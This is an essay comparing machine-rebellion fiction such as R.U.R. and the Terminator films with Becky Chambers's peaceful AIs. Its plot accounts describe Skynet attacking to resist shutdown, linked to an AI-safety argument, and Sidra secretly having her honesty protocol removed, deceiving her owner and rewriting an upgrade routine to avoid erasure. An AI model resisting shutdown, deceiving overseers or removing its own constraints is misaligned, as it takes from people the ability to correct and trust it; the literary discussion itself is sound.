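# Becky Chambers's peaceful AIs and the machine takeover story

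## Why machines rebel in fiction

Becky Chambers (born 1985) is an American science fiction writer, best known for two series in which people live alongside conscious machines. The Wayfarers novels began with *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, which she self-published in 2014 with Kickstarter funding, and ended in 2021 with *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within*. They won the Hugo Award for Best Series in 2019. The Monk and Robot novellas are *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), which also won a Hugo, and *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022). Her latest novel, *As You Wake, Break the Shell* (October 2026), belongs to neither series; Realms of My Mind's review (2026) lists it as the first book of a new one. The machines in Wayfarers and in Monk and Robot neither rise up against people nor rule them. Science fiction writers have been telling the opposite story for a century, and comparing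 the two raises the question of what would have to be true of a built mind, and of the people who built it, for it to turn on them.

The opposite is the takeover story, in which machines turn on the people who built them and destroy or rule them. Writers have given the machines very different reasons for rebelling.

### Four versions of the takeover

The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the first famous machine rebellion. His play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920; English version 1923) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. An island factory assembles Čapek's robots from a synthetic living substance rather than metal. Its general manager, Harry Domin, explains the design to a visitor, Helena Glory. He says that a human being plays the piano and likes going for walks, but a worker who only has to weave or count needs none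 of that, so the engineer who designed the robots left it out. Domin tells her that the best worker is the cheapest one. His company sells robots by the thousand as labourers, and governments buy them as soldiers.

Ten years later the robots revolt, and the people besieged in the factory argue about why for much of the third act. Dr. Gall, the head physiologist, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more like people. Helena had asked him to, hoping that robots who were a little more human could not hate human beings. "Nobody can hate man more than man," Domin replies. Busman, who keeps the accounts, doubts that Gall's changes matter, since there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He thinks the robots revolted because they came to outnumber people as customers kept ordering more. Alquist, the company's builder, blames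 everyone in the room for putting profit and progress first.

Radius, one of the altered robots, has already given his own reasons. He refuses to work and asks Helena to send him to the stamping mill, where the company grinds up defective robots. He tells her that he does not want a master and, a moment later, that he wants to be master over people.

Radius leads the uprising. The robots' manifesto orders them to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work. They let only Alquist live, because he works with his hands as they do. Their victory is worthless, since Helena has burned the formula for making robots, they cannot have children, and the last of them will wear out within twenty years. When Alquist asks why they destroyed everyone, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and tells him to read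 history. The 1923 English version cut a second robot leader, Damon, and gave some of his lines to Radius, which blurs a difference in the Czech text, where Radius wants to be lord over people and Damon believes in sacrifice for the good of the group. The play still ends with some hope. Two robots fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and Alquist calls them Adam and Eve. Čapek was disappointed that so many critics read the play as a work of despair.

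Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) offers no hope. People build AM, a computer, to fight a nuclear war. AM becomes conscious and kills everyone except four men and one woman, whom it keeps alive to torture. In *Do Androids Dream of Human Bodies?*, an article on Chambers's AIs, Agnieszka Dzięcioł-Pędich stresses that AM's hatred of its makers comes with its consciousness. Ellison's narrator, one of the five survivors, thinks AM hates people because they gave it a mind and nothing to do with it. AM can think, but it cannot wander or make anything of its own, and killing nearly everyone has not freed it.

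Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade that left behind a ban on "thinking machines". The ban covers even simple computers and calculators, and anyone who builds or owns one faces death. Dzięcioł-Pędich treats the ban as the aftermath of a machine revolt, and that fits the prequel she cites, which Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson published in 2002. In the 1965 novel, however, an old woman tells the hero that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people, who had the machines, enslave them. On that account, the machines did what their owners wanted and never rebelled.

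Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, is a computer network that the company Cyberdyne builds to run American nuclear defence. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future, Kyle Reese, says that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. He gives no other reason. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, learns quickly and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Filmsite's synopsis also describes the launch as retaliation for the attempted shutdown. The sequel therefore makes the attack partly self-defence, which is close to an argument from AI safety research that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown.

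Dzięcioł-Pędich sorts AI stories into three groups. In stories of rebellion, machines reject their makers' authority and try to annihilate them. Her example is AM, and Radius and Skynet also belong here. In the second group, machines become guardians, as she shows with Orson Scott Card's *The Memory of Earth* (1992). A benevolent computer called the Oversoul watches over the planet Harmony and interferes with its inhabitants' thoughts so that nobody can keep the idea of a weapon of mass destruction in mind. Harmony still has crimes and wars, but none that could wreck its civilization. When the Oversoul starts to break down, dreams of conquest return. The third group is stories of outlawed machines, such as *Dune*, in which people usually impose the ban after a revolt. These groups are useful but they overlap, because a guardian that edits people's thoughts has also taken over, even if it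 kills no one.

### Robots as slaves

Critics read the robot uprising as a slave uprising, which fits the origin of the word "robot." In *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, a 2020 essay later reprinted on his site Everything Is Horrible, Noah Berlatsky argues that robots have stood for enslaved people since Čapek invented them, and that stories of robot rebellion have long carried white fears of slave revolt. The robot nursemaid in Isaac Asimov's story "Robbie" (1940) reminds him of the loyal "Mammy" figure that *Gone with the Wind* had just made popular again. He sees the policeman who hunts runaway androids in *Blade Runner* (1982) as a slave catcher. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), a rich inventor tries to bend a sentient AI to his own purposes, the AI throws off its programming, and the audience is supposed to cheer for the inventor. Berlatsky is bothered most that robots count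 as good when they give their loyalty and their lives to their owners, as Arnold Schwarzenegger's character does in *Terminator 2*, and as bad when they resist.

Kanta Dihal, who studies the portrayal of AI in fiction, starts from the same history but reaches a different conclusion. Her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, in the book *AI Narratives*, begins with the old dream of a life of ease, which some people achieved by pushing their work onto an exploited underclass. Machines seemed to offer the same ease without victims, and they did as long as they supplied only muscle power. But a machine that does mental labour needs mental faculties, and these may also give it a claim to moral consideration. Human slaves were right to rebel, so intelligent machines might be too. Dihal develops this argument through *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels. A story can easily be both the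 slaveholder's nightmare that Berlatsky describes and the possibly justified revolt that Dihal sees, depending on whom the audience is rooting for.

Of the four cases, the reading of these machines as slaves fits *R.U.R.* best. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her and says the council bought them. But even here the reading explains only half of what Radius wants. A slave is justified in wanting no master, but not in wanting to rule over people or kill all of them. AM is closer to a prisoner than to a labourer. Skynet is harder still to see as a slave, since the army has given it control of the missiles, and in the future that Reese comes from, the forced labourers are the human survivors. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* offers a broader version of the reading, using HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.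 HAL finds out that the crew are plotting to turn him off, and has to face the horror of being "intelligent property". Any machine with a mind and an owner who can switch it off is in that position, including the Skynet of *Terminator 2*.

Dihal also worked with the philosopher Stephen Cave on a broader account of why the uprising keeps coming back. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* they surveyed 300 works, fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

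- Longer life goes with the fear of losing one's humanity.
- Freedom from work goes with the fear of becoming obsolete.
- The satisfaction of every desire goes with the fear that people will stop needing each other.
- Power over others, which they call dominance, goes with the fear of uprising.

A hope turns into its paired fear when humans lose control. The last pair fits AM and Skynet almost exactly, since armies build both machines to defeat other armies. *R.U.R.* contains two of the pairs. Domin wants to abolish toil and turn all of mankind into an aristocracy that lives off "millions of mechanical slaves". Once robots do all the work, women stop having babies, which is an oddly literal form of obsolescence, and the uprising follows.

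### A warning about makers, and a lesson in malice

The takeover story's main strength is that it often criticizes the machines' makers sharply. Hardly anyone in *R.U.R.* is caught by surprise. Universities petition to limit robot production because births are falling and they expect humanity to die out. The shareholders refuse, while governments want bigger armies and manufacturers want more workers. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded that production stop altogether, Gall tells her that people would stone such a man to death. Domin noticed signs of trouble six months before the revolt and ordered a warship so that his own party could escape. When he believes for an hour or so that the revolt has failed, he announces that every country will get its own factory. The new robots will speak different languages and learn to hate one another, which he expects to keep people safe. Busman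 says that demand, not management, controls output.

Even if the robots were not hateful and Radius had no wish to rule, the company would still be unable to stop selling something it has reason to fear. The *Terminator* films share some of these elements. Congress funds Skynet, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), after the heroes have prevented Skynet's creation, somebody else builds a different AI for cyberwarfare, with the same result. Such warnings can be useful long before anyone can prove them. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the journal *SFRA Review*, argues more generally that fiction lets the public reason about such scenarios. Readers can dismiss fears that turn out to be unfounded and give a fair hearing to those that would otherwise seem too far-fetched.

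The main complaint is that audiences learn to expect malice from machines. Films need villains, and a machine that hates people makes a better one than a bureaucracy does. The same *SFRA Review* article concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful AI. If they do, the effect could be large, because Hollywood's narratives dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, as Cave and Dihal (2023) write of their collection *Imagining AI*. The effect is uncertain, though, because a story can be widespread without viewers believing it, and plenty of people who have seen *The Terminator* use AI every day.

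Berlatsky's objection, that the bad robot is the one who resists, seems more serious. In a takeover story, the refusal to obey and the massacre come close together. In the second act of *R.U.R.*, Radius says he will not work for people, and by the end of the third he has had nearly all of them killed. The audience never finds out what a robot who only wanted to stop working would do. Chambers writes about such robots in Monk and Robot, where factory machines become conscious, stop working and leave. The AIs in her Wayfarers novels have owners and few rights, but they do not revolt. Dzięcioł-Pędich concludes that Chambers avoids the "AI destroys humanity" trope, or perhaps subverts it on purpose. Her spacefaring society bans AIs in lifelike bodies, a law that would fit a story about outlawed machines, but no uprising led to the ban.

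## The Wayfarers AIs: owned, restricted and not rebellious

The Wayfarers novels take place in the Galactic Commons, an alliance of species in which humans are a minor species. Its citizens buy both AIs that can only carry out scripted tasks and sentient AIs, which in these books means AIs with feelings and a point of view of their own. Dzięcioł-Pędich describes a market in which big producers sell standard models and small studios sell cleverer ones. Sellers encourage buyers to pick an AI that shares their cultural norms and to choose its personality traits. After installation, the AI starts to grow and change.

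Lovelace is a small-studio model for ships on long voyages. She has to obey direct commands about the ship. She can make suggestions to the crew but cannot give them orders, and she cannot edit her own code. If she goes too long without input, she is likely to develop quirks of performance and personality, a very mild case of what happens to AM in Ellison's story. Long-haul ships used to have screens where the AI could show a face. Crews became attached to their AIs and bought fewer new models, so the manufacturers removed the face.

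The law's harshest rules concern artificial bodies for AIs. *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016), the second novel, published in German as *Zwischen zwei Sternen*, opens with a government notice on body kits, artificial bodies that pass for living ones and can house an AI. The notice permits AIs in ships, orbital stations, buildings and transit vehicles, but allows only simple ones in delivery drones and repair robots. Anyone who builds a body kit faces 15 years in prison, and anyone who buys or owns one faces 10. When officers make an arrest, they deactivate the kit without saving the AI's core software, so the AI dies.

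### Lovey and the body she gave up

The first novel follows the crew of the *Wayfarer*, a ship that bores wormholes, and its Lovelace, whom they call Lovey. She and Jenks, the computer technician who installed her, are in love. She starts to think about having a body because she would like to be a fuller companion to him, eat with the crew and see the sky from the ground. She knows that with a body she could be in only one room at a time and would have to plug a cable into her head to look things up quickly.

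Lovey is annoyed with the Friends of Digital Sapients, a group that campaigns for AI rights, because its members assume that every AI wants a body. She calls this "an incredibly organic bias." She also worries that a sentient AI running the ship after her might be upset at not having the same choice. The alternative is a model whose makers designed it to be less intelligent and did not allow it to grow, and she is uneasy about living with one.

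Jenks buys a body kit for Lovey on the black market. Then the authorities arrest a crewmate, Corbin, for being a clone, and Jenks realises that if he and Lovey were caught, he would go to jail and eventually get out, but they would dismantle her. Lovey admits that she wanted the body mostly for his sake. Dzięcioł-Pędich describes Lovey's earlier list of reasons as a lie, which seems inconsistent with the second novel, where the same model cannot give a false answer. They decide to wait for the galaxy "to get a little kinder." Soon afterwards, damage to the ship leaves Lovey confused and unable to function. Jenks, his colleague Kizzy and their friend Pepper try to repair her, and when everything else fails, they reset her completely, which erases her.

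Lovey had almost everything she needed to make a free choice about having a body. She had time and information, and Jenks told her that any body she took should look the way she wanted. Even so, she compiled a database of the bodies he had found attractive. It is hard to say how much of the wish for a body was ever her own, but she was at least able to give it up.

### What Sidra agreed to

The AI who wakes up in Lovey's place knows the crew's names and jobs, but they are strangers to her, and she is afraid that they will uninstall her for not being Lovey. Pepper thinks that the new AI deserves to exist and that Jenks should not have to live with a constant reminder of what he lost. On the AI's first day, Pepper offers to move her into the body kit that Jenks bought and to find her a home and a job on Port Coriol, a busy trading world, and the AI accepts.

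The opening chapter, which Reactor published as an excerpt, begins when the new AI has been in her body kit for 28 minutes. As a ship she had cameras in every corner, and now she sees only a narrow cone in front of her. She has also lost her connection to the Linkings, the novels' version of the internet. When the kit starts breathing fast and clenching its fingers, she concludes that it is malfunctioning. Pepper explains that the kit is copying what a human body does in a panic. The AI cannot turn this off, because people would notice a face that moved only on command.

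Pepper skimmed the kit's user manual on the way over, but the new AI has not yet seen it. Pepper had not known that the AI cannot lie, which is a serious problem for someone about to live under a false identity. When the AI asks why Lovey would have wanted this, Pepper answers that Lovey had time to think about it and would have been prepared.

The new AI probably knew the legal risk, since the header on the government notice shows that a Lovelace system had called it up. She did not know what having a body would be like. Nobody threatened her, but saying no would have meant staying on a ship whose crew found her presence painful, with no legal rights if they decided to replace her.

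More time would have helped with some of this, and apart from the crew's grief, nothing obvious stopped Pepper from waiting a week and letting the AI read the manual. But the main difficulty would have remained, because a studio had built her to agree, so her agreement was poor evidence of what she wanted. She would presumably have agreed just as readily to stay. In Reactor's *Making Humans Happy* (2017), Niall Alexander points to a later passage in which she recalls leaving the ship because the crew was upset and because "it was in her design to be accommodating, to put others first." Publishers Weekly's short review, *A Closed and Common Orbit*, also attributes the move more to helping the crew than to any real choice.

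Pepper seems to partly understand this. When the new AI asks her for a name, she refuses because she thinks people in their position should choose their own. The new AI settles on Sidra, for no particular reason. Pepper's refusal is admirable, but by then their shuttle has already left the *Wayfarer*.

Sidra is slow to accept her body. She calls it "the kit" and says the face in the mirror belongs to someone else. She likes to sit in corners, where she can see everything, and Pepper's partner, Blue, rearranges the furniture so that she can. The kit's memory is limited, so she has to choose which memories to delete. She thinks of herself as the mistake that killed Lovey. At one point she wants to install herself in Pepper's house instead, but she gives up the idea after a bad argument.

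Much later she goes back to being a ship for a while and discovers that she now prefers the kit, because a ship's AI is only a tool and the kit lets her lead a life of her own. She ends up glad of a decision she was in no position to make at the time, but that was lucky and does not mean that Pepper's offer was fair.

### Learning to lie

The honesty protocol is the first restriction Sidra removes. She has to answer direct questions truthfully, so any stranger who asks the right one could get her killed and send Pepper and Blue to prison. Until she can change this, she gives answers that are vague or only technically true. She can see the directory that holds the protocol but cannot alter it. Pepper tries and fails to learn the programming language, so Sidra takes an online university course in it. She then asks Tak, a tattoo artist and her first friend outside the household, to make the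 edit, and they do not tell Pepper. Tak belongs to the Aeluons, one of the alliance's most powerful species. Tak had reacted badly on learning that Sidra was an AI, but later apologised.

Sidra secretly has a friend remove her honesty constraint. She uses her new freedom to protect her household, and then worries about whether Pepper would be proud of her or hurt. Takeover stories can start with this kind of change. In *R.U.R.*, Dr. Gall's tampering produces Radius, who leads the robot revolt.

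Sidra goes further when Pepper sets out to recover Owl, the AI who raised Pepper. Pepper and Blue want Sidra to stay behind because they are afraid of losing her too, but she installs herself on Pepper's ship anyway. She had dreaded emptying her memory banks ever since she got the body, but she does it to make room for Owl. As Owl's files come in, an upgrade routine treats Sidra as an old version and starts to overwrite her. Sidra refuses to be overwritten and modifies the routine, and both AIs survive.

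Sidra wants to go on existing, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*, but she only changes the one process that is erasing her. Her problem is also easier than Skynet's, because the threat comes from software that nobody meant to use against her, and stopping it harms no one. Neither novel makes Sidra face a person who is about to shut her down.

### Owl and the Mothers

Pepper tells Sidra, an AI, that she is helping her because it is right and because "I was raised by one." Half of *A Closed and Common Orbit* is about that childhood. Chambers told the journalist Andrew Liptak in the interview *Space belongs to you* (2021) that it grew out of her first rejected short story, about a girl building a spaceship in a junkyard.

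Pepper starts life as Jane 23, one of a batch of girls who sort scrap in a factory and have never seen the sky. A rogue society of genetic engineers created the girls as part of a slave class. Faceless machines called Mothers run the factory, punishing girls who ask questions and praising those who stay on task. This is the closest the novel comes to machines ruling over people, but the Mothers have not rebelled against anyone. They keep the children working for the society that created them, so the Mothers are closer to the obedient machines of *Dune* than to Skynet.

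When Jane is ten, an accident at the factory lets her escape. She finds Owl in a derelict shuttle among the scrap, and Owl teaches her to survive. Jane depends on Owl for almost everything, which gives Owl far more power over a human than Lovey or Sidra ever has. Owl uses that power to raise a child who can eventually leave. Card's Oversoul protects people by limiting what they can think, whereas Owl places no such limits on Jane and, from the start, answers questions that no one had answered for her before. M. L. Clark, reviewing the novel in Strange Horizons, sees the freedom to learn whatever one chooses as one of its main concerns, and treats Jane and Sidra as two newcomers on the same road to personhood.

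### Good by design?

In many recent novels about AI, the AIs don't revolt. Jill Walker Rettberg's *AIs that Care in Contemporary SciFi* lists Sidra as a friend and Owl as a parent, alongside the AIs of Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous* and Martha Wells's Murderbot series. Rettberg finds no rebellions in these books and sees a turn away from earlier science fiction, in which AIs tended to be hateful and angry. In *A Closed and Common Orbit by Becky Chambers*, a review of the novel for a bookseller, Dani Solomon started out comparing Sidra with HAL but dropped the comparison, partly because Sidra and Pepper want so little drama.

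Dzięcioł-Pędich points out that the novels never settle whether Chambers's AIs were programmed to be good or learned to be. A manufacturer would have good reason to give a ship's AI a caring disposition. But the AIs Dzięcioł-Pędich discusses also live among people who love and respect them, which may have shaped their characters.

The text gives part of an answer for Sidra, who says that her design made her accommodating and that her purpose is to keep people safe. Her design does not easily explain why she later deceives Pepper about her own code and defies Pepper over the rescue. In an October 2016 *Guardian* review that Dzięcioł-Pędich quotes, Adam Roberts called Chambers's AIs "memorable additions" to science fiction's thinking machines, and he enjoyed watching rational computer minds develop emotions. But Sidra panics within half an hour of getting a body, so she hardly lacks emotions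 at the start, though she does have to learn to want things for herself.

Dzięcioł-Pędich also notices that every sentient AI in the novels is female, and that all of them are gentle, caring and emotional. She wonders whether male AIs would have had the same traits or been closer to the dangerous machines that people usually predict. Shah and Sinha (2026), in *Utopian Spaces Beyond the Earth*, are more comfortable with Lovey's gender. They argue that because she has no sexed body, her gender comes from how she talks and how the crew treat her, which supports Judith Butler's theory of gender as something people do. Both points can be true, since Lovey may show that gender is performed even though a studio designed and sold the personality she performs.

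### Does the peace depend on the restrictions?

A sceptic could say that these AIs do not rebel because the Galactic Commons makes sure they can't. It owns them, blocks them from their own code and kills any it catches in a body. Dzięcioł-Pędich herself thinks the ban on self-editing is the main reason they have not redesigned themselves and gone off on their own. In Everything Is Horrible, Berlatsky complains that loyal robots echo Jim Crow-era stories of happy servitude. His complaint applies here too, since Lovey is cheerful, owned and devoted to her crew.

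Clark Seanor's essay in Strange Horizons strengthens the objection, although most of its examples are about organic characters. Seanor, who once loved the series, argues that it treats prejudice as a failing of individual bigots and rarely deals with power. The crew is a workplace that behaves like a family, and when Ohan, the navigator, chooses to die of an illness that is sacred in their religion, Corbin cures them without their consent. This counts towards Corbin's redemption. Seanor reads Sidra as an illegal migrant whose story follows the American Dream, since she arrives with nothing, works hard and eventually opens a business. On this reading, her success is entirely private and doesn't change the law.

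The novels plainly present the law on AIs as unjust. One character says that people treat AIs "like shit," and Pepper tells Sidra that the galaxy is trouble and that Sidra isn't. Shrake (2026), in *Exploring Gendered Lives of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Sidra's world as one that relies on AIs while constraining them, and reads their treatment as a critique of exploitation. Shah and Sinha observe that every citizen has an identity chip under the skin and is therefore a cyborg of a sort, but the law criminalizes only those like Lovelace. Ishaq and Saleem read the first novel as a model of peaceful coexistence between biological and artificial life, which seems too generous when one side can own the other.

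Sidra's story is good evidence against the sceptic. She escapes the ban on bodies and the honesty protocol, and by the end she is writing her own protocols, including one that hides when she is looking something up. The worst thing she does with this freedom is help steal Owl. Lovey's story supports the sceptic. She and Jenks give up the body kit because they are afraid of what the authorities would do to her, so in their case fear of the law keeps the peace. Since nearly everyone close to these AIs is kind, the novels never show what a sentient AI with a cruel owner would do.

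Sidra ends the second novel as the owner of a bar called Home. Owl lives there with her and sometimes borrows the kit to hug Pepper. An arrest would still kill Sidra, and nobody has offered her citizenship, which the robots in Monk and Robot are offered and turn down.

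## The Monk and Robot robots: leaving without a war

The robots of *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* begin as factory equipment on Panga, an Earth-like moon. Chambers gives their history in the first two pages, in an extract from a book by a monk called Brother Gil. Worlds Without End reprints the extract with the opening chapter. At first the robots had no self-awareness and worked beside people, but they gradually took over all the work. By the end of what Pangans call the Factory Age, factories ran for all twenty hours of the day with nobody in them. People were desperate for any kind of job, and industry was making the moon unfit to live on.

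Then, in the Awakening, machines that seemed no more complex than a pocket computer suddenly became conscious and put down their tools. People invited them to stay as free citizens, but the robots declined through a speaker they chose, Floor-AB #921. It said that robots had only ever known "a life of human design", from their bodies to the buildings they worked in. It thanked people for not keeping them there against their will, and said that the robots meant no disrespect but wanted to leave the cities and observe the wilderness, which nobody had designed. They left, and for about two centuries they had no contact with people.

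Nobody on Panga knows why the robots woke up. Gil describes, with some amusement, how monks argue over which of their gods was responsible. One sect says the God of Constructs took the robots away because people had begun using them to replace work rather than help with it. Another says the God of the Cycle was saving the moon from ruin. Gil would leave the question with the God of Mysteries. The Pangans could not explain the robots' minds, and they apparently did not ask for an explanation before offering the robots citizenship.

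Critics' wording suggests different answers to who freed the robots. Amal El-Mohtar, in an NPR review carried by WNYC as *A Monk And A Robot Meet In A Forest ... And Talk Philosophy*, writes that they "went on strike" and that people then decided to respect their agency and release them. Marie Anello, reviewing *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* in Strange Horizons, calls the Awakening a "global labor walkout". Buddhistdoor Global's *Praise for a Hopepunk Psalm* uses "robo-emancipation", which gives more of the credit to people.

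"Walkout" seems the best of these terms. The robots make no demands and never return to the factories, whereas strikers usually want better terms and expect to go back to work. But "emancipation" partly fits too, since Floor-AB #921 would have had no reason to thank anyone unless people could at least have tried to keep the robots by force.

### Half a continent

The two sides agreed on the terms of their separation in the Parting Promise. Gautam Bhatia, who reviewed the first novella in Strange Horizons, explains that people may not contact the robots, but the robots may return if they want to, in whatever way they choose. People have kept their side of the agreement for two hundred years.

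Humans also redivided the land, keeping half of Panga's only continent, leaving the other half to nature and barely touching the ocean. The robots live in the wild half, but Chambers does not present it as a robot country with its own borders and government. People mostly stay out of it. Parents and teachers tell them to keep to the trails, and road signs carry the same warning.

In Anello's account, the loss of robot labour forced the Pangans to face how unsustainable their industry had been, and they abandoned the factories and rebuilt their society around mutual support. They now have one City and many villages. They build towers from casein, a milk protein, and mycelium, the threads of fungi, and each person has a computer meant to last a lifetime. They use a digital currency, the peb, to acknowledge that someone has done something useful for the community. Everyone can see everyone else's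 balance. Sibling Dex, the travelling monk of the series' title, would take a friend's large debt as a sign that the friend was having a hard time.

The Pangans did not give up technology. They have monorails, 3-D printers and wind turbines, and only one community rejects automation, for fear of sliding back into the Factory Age. Chambers told the podcaster Sarah Wendell in 2021 that she has "a bone to pick" with the idea that nature and technology are separate. She sees technology as just tools, and thinks people can choose to make tools that work in harmony with the world around them. But she would happily get rid of extractive industry and unchecked growth. The opening of the sequel, which Macmillan released as *The Highway*, illustrates what she means by extraction. The first village on Dex's route is named after a huge stump, left from a time when loggers thought little of spending twenty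 minutes to kill a tree that had grown for a thousand years.

### What Mosscap wants

Dex has a good life in the City and cannot explain why it is not enough. They retrain as a tea monk, someone who travels between villages serving tea and listening to people's troubles, and become very good at it. Then they ride into the wilderness to look for crickets, which are nearly extinct, and a robot called Splendid Speckled Mosscap walks out of the forest. Mosscap has volunteered to find out how people are getting on by asking them, "What do humans need?"

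Before this, Mosscap wandered without a destination and watched things live and die, as Floor-AB #921 had said robots would do. Robots spend most of their time alone, and Mosscap thinks it would be perfectly good to spend the rest of its life in a cave watching stalagmites with another robot, Frostfrog. When Dex complains of having no purpose, Mosscap replies that animals have none either and that it is enough "to exist in the world and marvel at it."

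Bhatia thinks the robots have gone beyond refusing their factory jobs and no longer need a purpose at all. He sees this as the main barrier to Mosscap's understanding of people, who keep looking for one. Dex believes the search is part of being human, but Mosscap wonders whether somebody just taught people to think so. In a 2026 essay for Strange Horizons, Lyz Peel reads Dex's failure to find a purpose as the resolution of the first novella. Dex learns from Mosscap to be one more creature in an ecosystem and to pay attention to it.

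Brianna Best, in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, published in *SFRA Review* in 2023, prefers to call what the robots have "mechanical consciousness" rather than artificial intelligence. She borrows a distinction from the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, for whom intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being. She also avoids "artificial" because it would make Mosscap's mind sound unnatural next to Dex's. Her term fits the Awakening well, because Gil says only that the robots became aware, not that they became cleverer, and the first thing they chose was to go and look at a forest. It fits Mosscap less well, since Mosscap has a mission and worries about doing it badly.

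In Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Flash review*, Robin Murphy, a professor of computer science and engineering at Texas A&M University, calls the first novella "a lovely departure" from plots in which robots rise up and kill everyone. In Robohub's *Robot science fiction books of 2021* (2022), she adds that although it does not sound like a book about real robots, it has one of the most cogent explanations of agency and of how autonomy differs from automation. Roughly, an automated machine follows a procedure someone else has set, while an autonomous one can work out for itself what to do. The Awakening illustrates the difference because the robots keep the same bodies but can refuse afterwards.

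Mosscap is still willing to work. In the sequel it sets up the wagon's kitchen, lights the fire and offers to cook a bean stew while Dex has a shower. Dex is uncomfortable and says Mosscap really doesn't have to. "Of course I don't have to," Mosscap scoffs. It loves learning to use things and is delighted every time the fire catches.

Mosscap's question about human needs is harder to separate from service. A manufacturer built the first robots to supply what people needed, and two centuries later a robot comes back to ask what else they need. Noah Berlatsky objects to stories in which the good robot is the loyal one, and he might object to this one too. But Mosscap has no owner, and it tells Dex that spending its life in a cave would be just as good. Chambers told Wendell that asking people what they need is "where care starts", and that the alternative is to decide for them and try to fix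 them. That describes care between equals, which Mosscap and Dex are. When Dex protests that Mosscap is more than an object, it answers that it would never call Dex just an animal, and that they can have equal value without belonging to the same category.

### Bodies that wear out

The robots could live indefinitely by replacing their parts, but they decided not to. They had left the cities to understand nature, where everything dies, and Peel quotes Mosscap's explanation that immortal robots would be acting against what they wanted to understand. When robots break down, others build new robots from the parts that still work. Mosscap is one of these wild-built robots, and its central compartment, which came from a factory machine, is still stamped "643-143, Property of Wescon Textiles, Inc." Since nobody manufactures new parts, Peel concludes that the robots will eventually die out, and they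 seem to accept this.

The old parts also carry traces of the robots they came from. Mosscap calls these traces remnants, something between an instinct and a memory. It says, "I have a remnant of chairs, but I have never sat in one." It also feels dread near a ruined factory, although it has never worked in one. Peel compares remnants to epigenetic inheritance, in which a parent's experience can leave marks on the child.

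These robots therefore have a history of forced labour and something like a bodily memory of it. Mosscap has inherited fear, but no wish for revenge. In the sequel, it worries that people will dislike it because of what it reminds them of. Dex admits that a few might, but tells Mosscap that meeting it made the Awakening real in a way no museum could.

The robots' acceptance of death causes trouble when Mosscap starts to malfunction on the road. Mosscap calmly concludes that its life is over, as earlier robots did when they broke down. Dex cannot bear this and looks for a way to repair Mosscap. Their search leads to a village craftsman with a 3-D printer who works only in bioplastics. Mosscap survives, but Dex and Mosscap first argue about whether a robot should change its own body and who gets to decide.

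Anello calls Dex's reaction "all too human" and admires the debate. Dex also comes closest here to breaking Chambers's rule about care, by presuming to know what a friend needs before asking. Dex's affection puts more pressure on Mosscap than any owner does in these books. A robot that has renounced endless repair can presumably still accept one new part and keep its principles, just as a person can have an operation and still accept death. But Mosscap might not have looked for the part if it had been travelling alone.

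### Is the peace too easy?

Almost everyone in these novellas is kind, and some readers find this hard to believe. James Wallace Harris wrote in Classics of Science Fiction in November 2025 that he had given up on *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* because all its characters were too nice. Everyone is nice in Monk and Robot too, but to his surprise he did not miss an antagonist. He still finds gentle futures like Panga's appealing but not realistic, because he thinks any society robust enough to last will have countless conflicts and stresses. He also warns that readers who want to resist a bleak future will not do so by getting comfortable.

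Bhatia likes the book more but has a similar worry. He finds the near-total absence of coercion on Panga "almost too easy". Since Dex's unhappiness shows that the society is not perfectly harmonious, Bhatia wants to know what Pangans do when somebody's unhappiness turns violent. The essayist in Buddhistdoor Global has doubts about an earlier event, the Awakening, and finds the Pangans' generous response "downright out of character" for real people, given humanity's record of enslaving others and its dependence on fossil fuels.

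The fullest version of the complaint comes from an admirer, Kurt David, in *Feeling Solarpunk* (2023). David was a public school teacher and union activist before exhaustion drove him to graduate school. He fears that solarpunk, fiction about sustainable societies that usually run on solar power, may be his "guiltiest pleasure". He points out that Chambers gives no blueprint for reaching Panga's utopia. She starts the story centuries after the transition and leaves out the rough politics it must have taken. She says even less about how Pangans ended oppression based on identity.

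Chambers wanted to offer "pure comfort for an adult audience", as she told Daryl Maxwell in *Interview With an Author*, and never intended to write that history. She also told him that on many days she writes hopeful futures in defiance of her own mood. She explained to Wendell that she and her tired friends kept putting off acclaimed dramas to watch cartoons and cooking shows, and that she wondered whether a book about adults could soothe them in the same way. She has also said in an interview on Metacast that readers can think about the ideas if they want to.

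The best defence of the books is that they are about a different problem, which is what people still want once they have enough. Dex has food, friends, freedom and useful work, and still wakes up feeling that "every day is a slog". A villain or a famine would give Dex something to do and distract from that question. Anello reads the series this way, though she admits she scoffed when she first read that nobody competes over pebs. Best defends the low stakes as a rest from the constant drive to produce, and argues that sincerity need not be uncritical. David ends up defending the books too. He thinks people fighting for a better world need to feel what living in it might be like, although Mosscap's advice to just live is no use to them yet.

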